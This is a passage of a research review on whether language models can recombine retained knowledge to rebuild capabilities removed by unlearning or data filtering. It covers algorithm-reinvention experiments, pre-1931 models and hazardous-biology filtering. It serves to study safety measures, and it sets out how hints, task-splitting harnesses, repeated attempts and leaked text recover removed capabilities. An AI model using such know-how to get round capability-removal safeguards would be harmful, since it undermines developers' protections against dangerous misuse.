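As the chain gets longer, sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that a model recovers from an error only by chance, which makes c tiny, so long chains nearly always fail. But a model that checks its work can correct its errors deliberately. If it repairs half of its broken chains at each step, c is 0.5, and with ε at 0.05 the success rate levels off at about 91 percent.

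Checking each step before moving on works even better. Suppose a perfect checker finds every wrong step and the model retries it once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 percent of the time, so all ten steps succeed 97.5 percent of the time. If the checker finds only 80 percent of the errors and never rejects a correct step, the success rate is about 89 percent. If the model instead repeats the whole chain, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 94 percent of the time, but someone has to identify which one. That is easy when the answer is a program that can be tested by running it, and much harder when only a laboratory experiment could show whether the answer is correct.

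Retries help less when a model repeats its errors, and a model that lacks one of the skills will fail at the same step every time. Sun and colleagues found that on one type of problem, the models' accuracy at the highest difficulty stayed at zero even after dozens of attempts. Checking can also make answers worse. In about 38 percent of its wrong answers to the easiest problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had found the correct answer and then changed it.

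Accumulated calculation errors do not fully explain why accuracy falls on harder problems either. When DeepSeek-R1 got matrix problems wrong, its individual calculations were more accurate on the harder ones, but it calculated less and guessed more. Calculation made up about 65 percent of its reasoning at the lowest difficulty and less than 40 percent at the highest.

### What decides whether the parts combine

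The most consistent finding is that a model needs practice with some combinations of skills, though not the one it is tested on. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations that programmers use to organise data. For example, a model starts with the list 1, 2, 3, inserts a 4 before the last number, deletes the first number and reports the result, 2, 4, 3. They trained small models with reinforcement learning on either single operations or sequences of them. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

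The difference was largest when a model had to work through several branches and merge their results. On these tasks, the model trained on single operations performed each one almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the full task quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew.

He and colleagues explain this with a bound. If a model makes an error on a fraction ε of single operations, its probability of failing a task of n operations is at most

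$$C_n\,\varepsilon.$$

The factor Cₙ measures how well training on single operations covers the situations that arise in the full task. It is at least n when the model can get through every earlier step, and larger if those situations were rare in training. For ten operations and a 5 percent error rate, even the best coverage guarantees only that the model fails at most half the time. If the task includes a situation that never arose in training, such as a choice between several next operations, there is no guarantee.

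Ordinary models are trained on far more combinations of skills than the models in these experiments. *Composition-RL* (2026) uses chains of mathematics problems in which each problem after the first depends on the previous answer. After reinforcement learning on single problems only, four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters solved between 40 and 70 percent of chains of three. Reinforcement learning on chains of two raised this to between 69 and 80 percent. A general-purpose model is therefore likely to have some ability to combine whatever skills it retains.

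That ability may still be limited to methods the model has already learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way. They then gave them reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. The model that had seen both methods learned to pick the right one for each puzzle and reached at least 95 percent accuracy. Models that had seen only one levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent, and none discovered the other method. Removing a strategy may therefore have a more lasting effect than removing one particular combination of skills.

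Success also depends on a combination's depth and shape. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game Countdown and found that models could reuse familiar parts in expressions of a new shape. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, so the number of missing steps alone is a poor guide to how hard a combination is.

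Written reasoning lets a model use the result of one step in the next, which is also how models joined two facts from separate documents. Written reasoning does not teach a model to combine skills, since the models that ignored nested functions also reasoned in writing. In preliminary tests, He and colleagues found that making models report their intermediate results lowered their final accuracy, so evaluators should let a model reason in its own way.

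Feedback on the model's own attempts seems to help it go beyond its training examples. When He et al. trained a model to imitate worked solutions, it did well on problems of the sizes it was trained on but much worse on larger ones. Performance dropped less with reinforcement learning, which uses such feedback. Supervised training succeeded in Skill-Mix, so this feedback is not always necessary, although the texts there combined at most five skills.

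Software around a model can also do some of the combining. Zhang and colleagues tested a *harness*, a program that manages what the model sees, in which the model writes code to split a long task into short pieces. A new call to the model handles each piece, so every call can resemble what the model was trained on even if the whole task is new. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model in this harness could handle versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the harness improved less. A user who knows how to divide a task could do the same by hand. A developer who has removed a capability should therefore test the model on the whole task in one prompt, on the task in pieces, and in such a harness.

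## Whether models can reinvent deleted algorithms

Experiments with invented functions show whether a model can combine parts it has practised, but a developer who removes a capability needs to know whether the model can rebuild a real method from the related knowledge it retains. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 textbook algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving a kind of problem). They deleted one algorithm at a time from a model, then gave the model a programming problem that requires that algorithm.

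Zhao and colleagues used unlearning on three trained models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B. Training a new model on data that never mentions the algorithm would be the most direct approach, but it costs too much. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B reason at length before they answer.

### Deleting an algorithm

The unlearning has two stages. In the first, the model learns to respond as if the algorithm were unfamiliar. The researchers took questions about the algorithm, replaced its name with a random string and collected the original model's answers, which showed no recognition of the name. They then put the real name back and trained the model on about 3,000 of these examples.

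The second stage was reinforcement learning on 40 to 60 questions, some of which named the algorithm while others only described a problem it solves. The researchers started each answer with the words "Okay, I remember it:" so that the model could not succeed by learning to open with a refusal. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the answers and rewarded those that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. The model also trained on about 20,000 ordinary mathematics and coding examples to preserve its other skills.

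On about 50 test questions per algorithm, on average, 96, 94 and 90 percent of the three models' answers showed no knowledge of the algorithm.

### Solving a problem that needs it

Each programming problem has a time limit that rules out the common slower methods. The model can run code in a Python interpreter and has up to 20 rounds to find a program that passes the tests. When a submission fails, a *verifier* explains what went wrong. The verifier is the same unlearned model, so it adds no outside knowledge, and it is instructed not to reveal the solution.

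The researchers also read every program that passed the tests. They rejected one that was supposed to find the item filling more than half of a list. It checked 64 positions chosen by a fixed formula, so it would fail on a list designed to defeat it.

The models attempted each problem with no hint, with a general hint about the approach, and with step-by-step instructions in words. They had 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level. The table shows the share of the 20 algorithms that each model recovered at least once.

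| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95% | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85% | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 55% | 70% | 100% |

For nine of the algorithms, no model succeeded without a hint. The models did worse on harder algorithms, with difficulty measured by the ratings that a programming website gives to related problems. Of the 12 algorithms with low ratings, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but no model recovered any of the six with higher ratings.

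The exception among the easy algorithms was majority vote, which finds the item that fills more than half of a list while storing only one candidate and one count. The count goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it does not. When the count is zero, the next item becomes the candidate. This takes only a few lines of code, but a method that is easy to carry out can still depend on an idea that is hard to find. The success rate of both reasoning models fell from about 95 percent to zero.

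### Dijkstra and Strassen

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest distance from one place to every other. Suppose one-way roads lead from town 1 to town 2 (length 10), from town 1 to town 3 (length 5) and from town 3 to town 2 (length 2). Starting from town 1, the nearest town is town 3, so no detour can shorten the way there and its distance of 5 is final. Going through town 3 reduces the distance to town 2 from 10 to 7. The algorithm then repeats these steps from the nearest remaining town.

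A model that has unlearned this algorithm still knows closely related ones. The Bellman-Ford algorithm reduces distances in the same way, but goes over all the roads repeatedly instead of starting with the nearest town. Prim's algorithm, which connects all the towns with the least total length of road, picks the nearest town first. The deleted algorithm is therefore only one step beyond what the model still knows. Without hints, Gemma recovered it in 88.3 percent of attempts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking in 55.5 percent and Qwen3-4B-Instruct in 8.6 percent.

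Some of this was probably memory. All three models forgot Dijkstra's algorithm the least thoroughly, with forgetting rates of 72 to 82 percent. In one successful attempt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking first submitted Bellman-Ford, which was too slow. It then wrote that it could meet the limit "if we don't use a heap" and scanned all the remaining towns for the nearest one. A heap is a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item, and textbook versions of Dijkstra's algorithm often use one. The remark suggests that the model remembered such a version, although the idea of a heap could also have come from the prompt, which listed Python's heap module.

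Gemma did better on this problem after unlearning than before, when it succeeded 52.3 percent of the time. The original model may have tended to recall the version with a heap, which is slower when there are many roads. Its score rose to 84.4 percent when the instructions told it to scan the towns, which fits this explanation.

Strassen's algorithm multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method needs eight multiplications for two-by-two matrices, and Strassen's needs seven. Larger matrices can be split into quarters and treated the same way, so the saving builds up. Consider

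$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ordinary method gets the 22 from 1 × 6 + 2 × 8. Strassen's method adds 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 to (1 + 2) × 8 = 24. Both use two multiplications for that entry, but Strassen's method also uses the 24 to compute the 19, and such reuse reduces the total to seven multiplications. Each step is elementary arithmetic, and the difficulty is finding seven products that work.

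No model found the seven products without hints, even though the problem gave a strong clue by asking for a running time proportional to n raised to the power log₂7, which points to seven multiplications on matrices of half the size. A general hint to split the matrices into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications did not help either. With the step-by-step hint, Gemma succeeded in 88.3 percent of attempts and Qwen3-4B-Thinking in 25 percent, but this was copying rather than reinvention because the hint listed all seven products. Before unlearning, Gemma had scored 60.9 percent without hints and both Qwen models had scored zero, so only Gemma's score fell.

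### Hints as a user's contribution

A hint represents a user supplying something the model lacks. With the general hint, at least one model recovered five of the nine algorithms that no model had found without a hint. One was the Knuth-Morris-Pratt (KMP) algorithm, which searches for a phrase in a text without going back over letters it has already read. Qwen3-4B-Thinking went from never finding it to finding it in 15.6 percent of attempts. When Bellman-Ford was the deleted algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's success rate rose from zero to 83.6 percent.

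The general hints differ in how much they reveal, so the gains don't measure the effect of a fixed amount of help. The hint for Dijkstra's algorithm gives its central rule, to take the nearest unvisited place first, while the hint for Strassen's mostly restates the goal. Removing the algorithm offers little protection against a user who could write the step-by-step hints, because that user would already have the method and would need the model only to turn it into code.

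The verifier's feedback raised success rates but did not help models recover additional algorithms. With feedback, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate rose from 20.5 to 30.1 percent, but it recovered half of the algorithms either way. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the verifier, the rate was 36.6 percent. Without feedback, the models wrote less in each round and sometimes blamed the tests, a pattern Zhao and colleagues call *thought collapse*.

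They also found that extra attempts were more likely than extra rounds to add new algorithms, so more attempts might turn some of the nine zeros into successes. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all 128 attempts about 28 percent of the time. A user who can test programs automatically could run thousands of attempts.

### Blocking the algorithm's name

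In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues stopped the models from writing the names of algorithms by blocking the tokens that begin those names, without deleting anything. After the first blocks, the models still produced misspellings such as "DJikstra", so the researchers repeated the search for names up to three times. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the final list of blocked tokens for Qwen3-4B-Thinking had 42 tokens.

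They tested four reasoning models, including two larger ones, without hints.

| Model | Average success, names allowed | Average success, names blocked | Algorithms solved at least once, names blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 18 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 20 of 20 |

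Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memory and use the name to retrieve the method. Blocking tokens also interferes with ordinary reasoning, but average scores on separate coding and mathematics tests fell by only 3.7 and 6.0 points. That is too little to explain the largest drops, such as the fall in Gemma-4-12B's success rate from 88.3 percent to zero on Pollard's rho, a method for finding a factor of a large number.

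The model failed 128 times in a row even though it still had everything it had learned about Pollard's rho, so repeated failure after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Success with an algorithm's name blocked also does not prove that a model reinvented it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the Dijkstra problem under that condition with almost the same program as before, so it may have recalled the method another way.

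In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead remove cues from the question by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology, then ask models to solve them. The models have usually read about the discoveries, so it is still unclear whether they derived the answers or remembered them.

### Errors in both directions

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate after unlearning as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to invent these algorithms, because any knowledge that remains would help. Some probably did remain, since the unlearning used questions about concepts and deliberately excluded programming tasks. A model might therefore lose the explanation of an algorithm and keep the code. Kadane's algorithm finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. Qwen3-4B-Thinking showed no knowledge of it in the forgetting test but solved the problem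 in 96.1 percent of attempts, so either the algorithm is easy to reinvent or the model still had the code.

But unlearning can also lower the recovery rate by damaging the model, in which case the rate is not an upper limit. Gemma's average score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, fell from 82.2 to 68.0 percent, and to 45.6 percent after one of the deletions.

The step-by-step hints help show which failures came from damage. For four of the nine unrecovered algorithms (Hierholzer, Manacher, Stoer-Wagner and Hungarian), no unlearned model given full instructions succeeded more than about 31 percent of the time, while the original Gemma given the same instructions succeeded at least 71 percent of the time on each. A model that can't code a method from a description would probably fail even if it had the right idea. For the other five, at least one model succeeded in 75 percent or more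 of its attempts once it had the instructions, so it had lacked only the idea. Five is therefore a safer count than nine for the algorithms that models of this size could not reinvent.

Even those five may be partly due to how the reward worked. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge was instructed to withhold the reward from any answer that correctly stated the central mechanism, even as "a fresh derivation". One training question asked how to find a shortest path when no road has negative length, and a model that worked out the answer by itself would have been penalised. If the same rule applied to the other algorithms, the training may have taught the models to suppress the idea as well as forget it.

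Unlearning also changed the models in ways unrelated to forgetting. When given step-by-step instructions for breadth-first search, a simple way to explore a network, the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded 1.6 percent of the time, while the unlearned version succeeded 75 percent of the time. The researchers ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

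### What much stronger models construct

The leading models of late 2026 can construct far more from known material than these small ones. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the key to the proof was a newly constructed differential equation, and that the result also settles two other central conjectures. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems out of about 4,000 attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that these took about three hours of computation each on average, and that one major proof presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. An OpenAI model had also solved a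 problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, though the mathematician Melanie Wood told Scientific American that the literature already contained very similar ideas. Nobody had proved these results before, so the models could not have recalled the proofs. They had all the surrounding mathematics to work with, as would a model that had lost only one dangerous method. The failures of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters are therefore a poor guide to what a leading model could rebuild.

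### Deleting everything that leads to a result

Zhao and colleagues deleted each algorithm but left related algorithms in place. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, had proposed a stricter test, in which the experimenter deletes a result together with its *forget-closure*. The forget-closure includes every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate results that entail it, and the chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct it. The model has to derive the result again using only permitted axioms and tools, and the experimenter checks its answer with a proof checker or hidden tests.

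Yang ran no experiments but suggested KMP as a first case. The experimenter would delete the algorithm and explanations of its prerequisites from the model, then ask it for an efficient way to search text. Yang also proposed checking the deletion more thoroughly by asking indirect questions, looking for traces of the algorithm inside the model, and testing whether a little retraining brings it back.

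Taken literally, the proposal makes reinvention impossible, because it amounts to deep unlearning. The axioms of mathematics entail every theorem provable from them, so deleting everything that entails a theorem would mean deleting axioms too. An experimenter therefore has to decide which building blocks to leave. Reinventing Dijkstra's algorithm would be much more impressive if the model kept only addition and comparison than if it kept Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm, which are closely related to Dijkstra's. A developer faces the same choice about how much harmless knowledge to delete.

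Yang argues that reinventing a deleted algorithm would show that a model can generate knowledge, and that failing to do so would show that it depends on stored fragments. The second inference is too strong, because unlearning might have damaged the model's general ability or taught it to avoid the answer. Training a model only on text written before the algorithm's discovery would avoid both problems, since there would be nothing to unlearn.

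## Whether a model trained on text from before 1931 can reach later knowledge

A model trained only on old text never learned what people discovered later, so it gives a cleaner test of recomposition than a model that has unlearned an algorithm. This holds only if no later text gets into its training data.

A cheaper approach would be to disguise the discovery so that a modern model doesn't recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an attempt with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model was given pairs of rival theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and asked to identify which one was a reinterpretation. Its accuracy was 87 percent when the theories had their usual names and 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when meaningless labels replaced every name.

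The paper concludes that the model was recalling the history instead of judging the theories. But two of the five pairs were invented, so the model can't have read about them, and hiding the names also lowered its accuracy on those, from 83 to 25 percent. Names carry meaning, so hiding them makes a problem harder even for someone who has never heard of the answer. The model may also have recognized relativity without the names, since it was right every time with or without them.

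### The 1930 model and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the largest model of this kind. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because US copyright had expired on works up to that date. The researchers also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation.

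To check the cutoff, they measured how surprising talkie found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The measure is

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}},$$

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. So the model had learned far less about the later period, though an average over many events can't rule out that it had learned about a few of them.

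The modern twin did better on tests of knowledge, as expected, since some questions concern things that didn't exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

Poor transcription probably explains part of the remaining gap. Software had to read all the old text from paper, and it makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 percent. Levine and colleagues suspect the range of subjects in the old text also matters.

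The wording of a test can also put models trained on old text at a disadvantage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed the modern topics from a common-sense test about everyday scenes and rewrote the rest in old-fashioned prose. The rewriting raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36 to 40 percent and lowered that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, from 66 to 54 percent. But it made little difference to talkie's accuracy, so wording is unlikely to explain much of the gap between talkie and its twin.

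### Learning to program from a few examples

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems marked by running the answers. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 tries at each problem and needed only one success.

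The researchers tested pairs of old-text and modern models at different levels of training computation. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, but their scores rose slowly and steadily as training computation increased. Every correct solution from the old-text models was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

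In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. The encoder numbers the letters from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*, adds 5, and takes the remainder after dividing by 26 so that the alphabet wraps around:

$$\text{encoded} = (\text{letter} + 5) \bmod 26.$$

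The letter *y* is number 24. Adding 5 gives 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, so *y* becomes *d*. To decode, talkie copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus:

$$\text{letter} = (\text{encoded} - 5) \bmod 26.$$

For *d*, this gives 3 − 5 = −2. In Python, the remainder of −2 divided by 26 is 24, because −2 is 24 more than −26, so *d* turns back into *y*.

Levine and colleagues suggest that talkie understood inverse functions. It could have learned from old books that decoding undoes encoding and that subtraction undoes addition, while the prompt supplied everything it needed to know about Python. In that case, the model and the prompt each contributed what the other lacked, as when a user and a model combine what they know.

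But with a hundred tries, talkie could have succeeded by luck. A model that usually copied the encoder unchanged and put in the minus sign on only 3 percent of its tries would have a 95 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in a hundred independent tries. One could check this by counting how often talkie made other small changes, such as replacing the 5 with another number. If the minus sign was much more common than equally easy changes that don't work, then talkie was probably using what it had learned about inverses.

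Even on the generous reading, talkie got only one small step beyond its examples. It is also a weak model by the standards of 2026. Levine and colleagues planned to follow it in the summer of 2026 with a model comparable to GPT-3 (2020). Their page still lists that model as planned. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Until someone trains larger models on old text, talkie's failures are weak evidence about what a leading model could work out.

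### How later facts got past the filter

Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents containing words and short phrases that looked out of place before 1931, but it missed some. When they asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three laws he had signed. A well-read person in 1930 might have guessed the name, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York, but not the laws. Talkie dated two of them to 1935, although both passed in 1933, so it had probably picked up only fragments. It had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

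Later facts can get into the training text when a new edition of an old book adds an introduction or footnotes, or when a catalogue gives the wrong date. Luo and colleagues took nearly 98 percent of the text for their model, TypewriterLM, from a collection of Harvard's library books, in which the date recorded for a journal may be the year the journal began. A volume printed decades later could therefore pass a filter set to 1913. They traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes.

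Direct questions don't reliably reveal a leak. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports an answer from talkie that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." Someone who asked only that question would have concluded that the filter had worked, even though the model had stored details of the war.

A larger set of questions can miss leaks as well. Luo and colleagues gave historical models descriptions of 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025 and asked them to explain each event and give its year. The table shows how often the models gave any correct information beyond the description, whether or not they got the year right.

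| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

When an answer also had to give the right year, talkie scored zero on all 1,025 events after its cutoff, even though Levine and colleagues had already found that it contained knowledge of several later events. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a filter removed everything it was meant to remove.

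The models that showed the least leakage also recalled the least overall. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled almost nothing from its own period, so it would probably have recalled almost nothing from any later documents that leaked into its training data. If a small model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge, that is therefore weak evidence that a larger model trained on the same data would lack it too, since the larger model may recall passages that the small one does not.

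These leaks matter for any developer who claims to have filtered a subject out completely. Two research teams made a serious effort to filter by publication date, which is about as simple a criterion as a filter could have, and both let later text through. Deciding whether a passage is hazardous takes more judgement than checking its date. But a few stray passages do not necessarily give a model a capability. Talkie's muddled account of Roosevelt's laws would not help anyone draft such a law, although a leaked sentence containing the single missing idea could help much more.

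Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training, when researchers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and chat with it. After this training, an earlier version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each training answer to use only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". They still used a modern model to write some of the questions, which human annotators checked for later knowledge.

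### The 1911 relativity test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This would be a much harder test than writing short Python programs. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for scientific breakthroughs in general.

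The year is a good choice for studying recomposition because many of the prerequisites for general relativity were already in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and later argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Mathematicians could already calculate with curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. The answer would also be easy to check. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, and general relativity gives about twice as much. A model that derived the larger figure would therefore have gone beyond the 1911 paper.

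But Einstein wrote these papers in German, and talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English. A model for this test would need text in several languages and a far better filter for later text than talkie's, because a single later textbook on relativity in the training data could let the model repeat the theory instead of working it out.

The closest attempt so far used Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. According to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026), Hla wanted it to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment in which a person in a closed elevator cannot tell whether gravity or the elevator's acceleration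 is pressing them to the floor. This was a substantial hint, because that idea led Einstein towards general relativity.

Machina Mirabilis mostly failed and tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the ideas. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect. That may have been luck, or the model may have drawn on Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which nineteenth-century books discuss. The idea could also have come from a modern model. Luo and colleagues report that Hla's GPT-1900, also trained on text from before 1900, was trained to follow instructions using answers that modern models had written freely. If Machina Mirabilis was trained in the same way, those answers might have contained hints of later physics.

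Fluent answers are weak evidence of later knowledge in tests like this. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that explained the internet in the language of imperial officials setting manufacturing quotas. The explanation was entirely wrong, though its grammar was flawless. A generous reader could see a resemblance to modern ideas in some answers like this, so a calculated number or a program that runs is better evidence than a suggestive phrase.

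Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models could not pass the relativity test. Zahavy divides Einstein's work into two stages, forming the theory's basic assumptions and deducing their consequences. A modern language model could plausibly do the second. But Einstein could not deduce the assumptions, since they were the starting point, and he had too few observations to generalise from. He therefore had to leap to a new explanation, which Zahavy believes language models are structurally unable to do.

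An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gives this view some support. Science and Technology Daily reports that they gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different wrong law for each system instead of the single law of gravity behind them all. But a specialised model given only orbits can't draw on centuries of written physics, so its failure doesn't settle what a language model could do.

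Zahavy's argument also overstates how much a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to work out for itself to reach general relativity. Einstein had by then published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so the model could learn it from the literature. It would still have to connect that idea with the mathematics of curved space, and nobody has yet tested a strong enough model to know whether it could.

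If Zahavy is right, removal should last longest for a capability that depends on a leap of this kind. It should still fail once a user supplies the idea, because Zahavy expects that a modern model could deduce the rest.

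## What filtering and unlearning hazardous biology leave within reach

Removing hazardous biology is a narrower task than removing everything after a certain date, because the developer wants to keep the rest of biology. Several research teams have trained models to test how far the two can be separated.

### A test built from neighbouring knowledge

Most work on filtering and unlearning hazardous biology relies on a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts on biology, chemistry and computer security. Because questions about actual weapons would have been dangerous to publish, the experts asked about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is close to it or forms part of it.

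This design relies on Li and colleagues' expectation that unlearning the earlier or component knowledge will make a model lose much of what builds on it. That is reasonable if the hazardous knowledge has only one set of prerequisites. But if it has alternative prerequisites, a model could fail every question in the test and still have another way to reach the hazardous knowledge.

Li and colleagues checked the public test against 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. One model's scores on the two sets were similar both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to be a fair guide to knowledge of more hazardous facts, at least for that model. But both sets test one piece of knowledge at a time, and Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the pieces. They take a low score to mean that a model probably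 lacks the knowledge, although suppressed knowledge would also produce a low score.

Multiple-choice questions also let a model score above chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text. It lowered the biology scores of three models from between 64 and 75 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. Always choosing the longest option would have scored higher, so the models had probably lost both the facts and some of their ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

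RMU lowered the models' scores on a broad test of 57 subjects by only one or two points. Li and colleagues broke down one model's results by subject and found that it had kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of the introductory material closest to the removed topics.

### Leaving the documents out

O'Brien and colleagues removed the documents before training instead. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents, 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a final stage of higher-quality text. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored about half of them. The classifier used less than 1 percent of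 the computation needed for training.

Much of what such a filter removes is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They trained only until the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, which is barely more than always picking the longest option achieves, so they made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the researchers never show the model the options together, and they measure the probability it assigns to each one.

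On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with Circuit Breaking, a method that also scrambles internal responses. On the second, the filtered models scored no better than chance. These results would be expected if the filtered models had lost the facts but could still guess well from a list of options. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

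However, the filter's key terms came from the same papers that Li and colleagues had used to write the test questions. The scores may therefore overstate how much hazardous biology the filter removed beyond the topics in those papers.

The removal was fairly durable. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a lot of training in absolute terms, and suggest that assembling suitable text would be harder than the training itself.

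They also offer an explanation for why filtering worked here when earlier attempts to filter out toxic language had mixed results: precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. If they are right, filtering should work better for capabilities that depend on particular facts than for those that mainly require combining ordinary skills.

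### Supplying the missing passage

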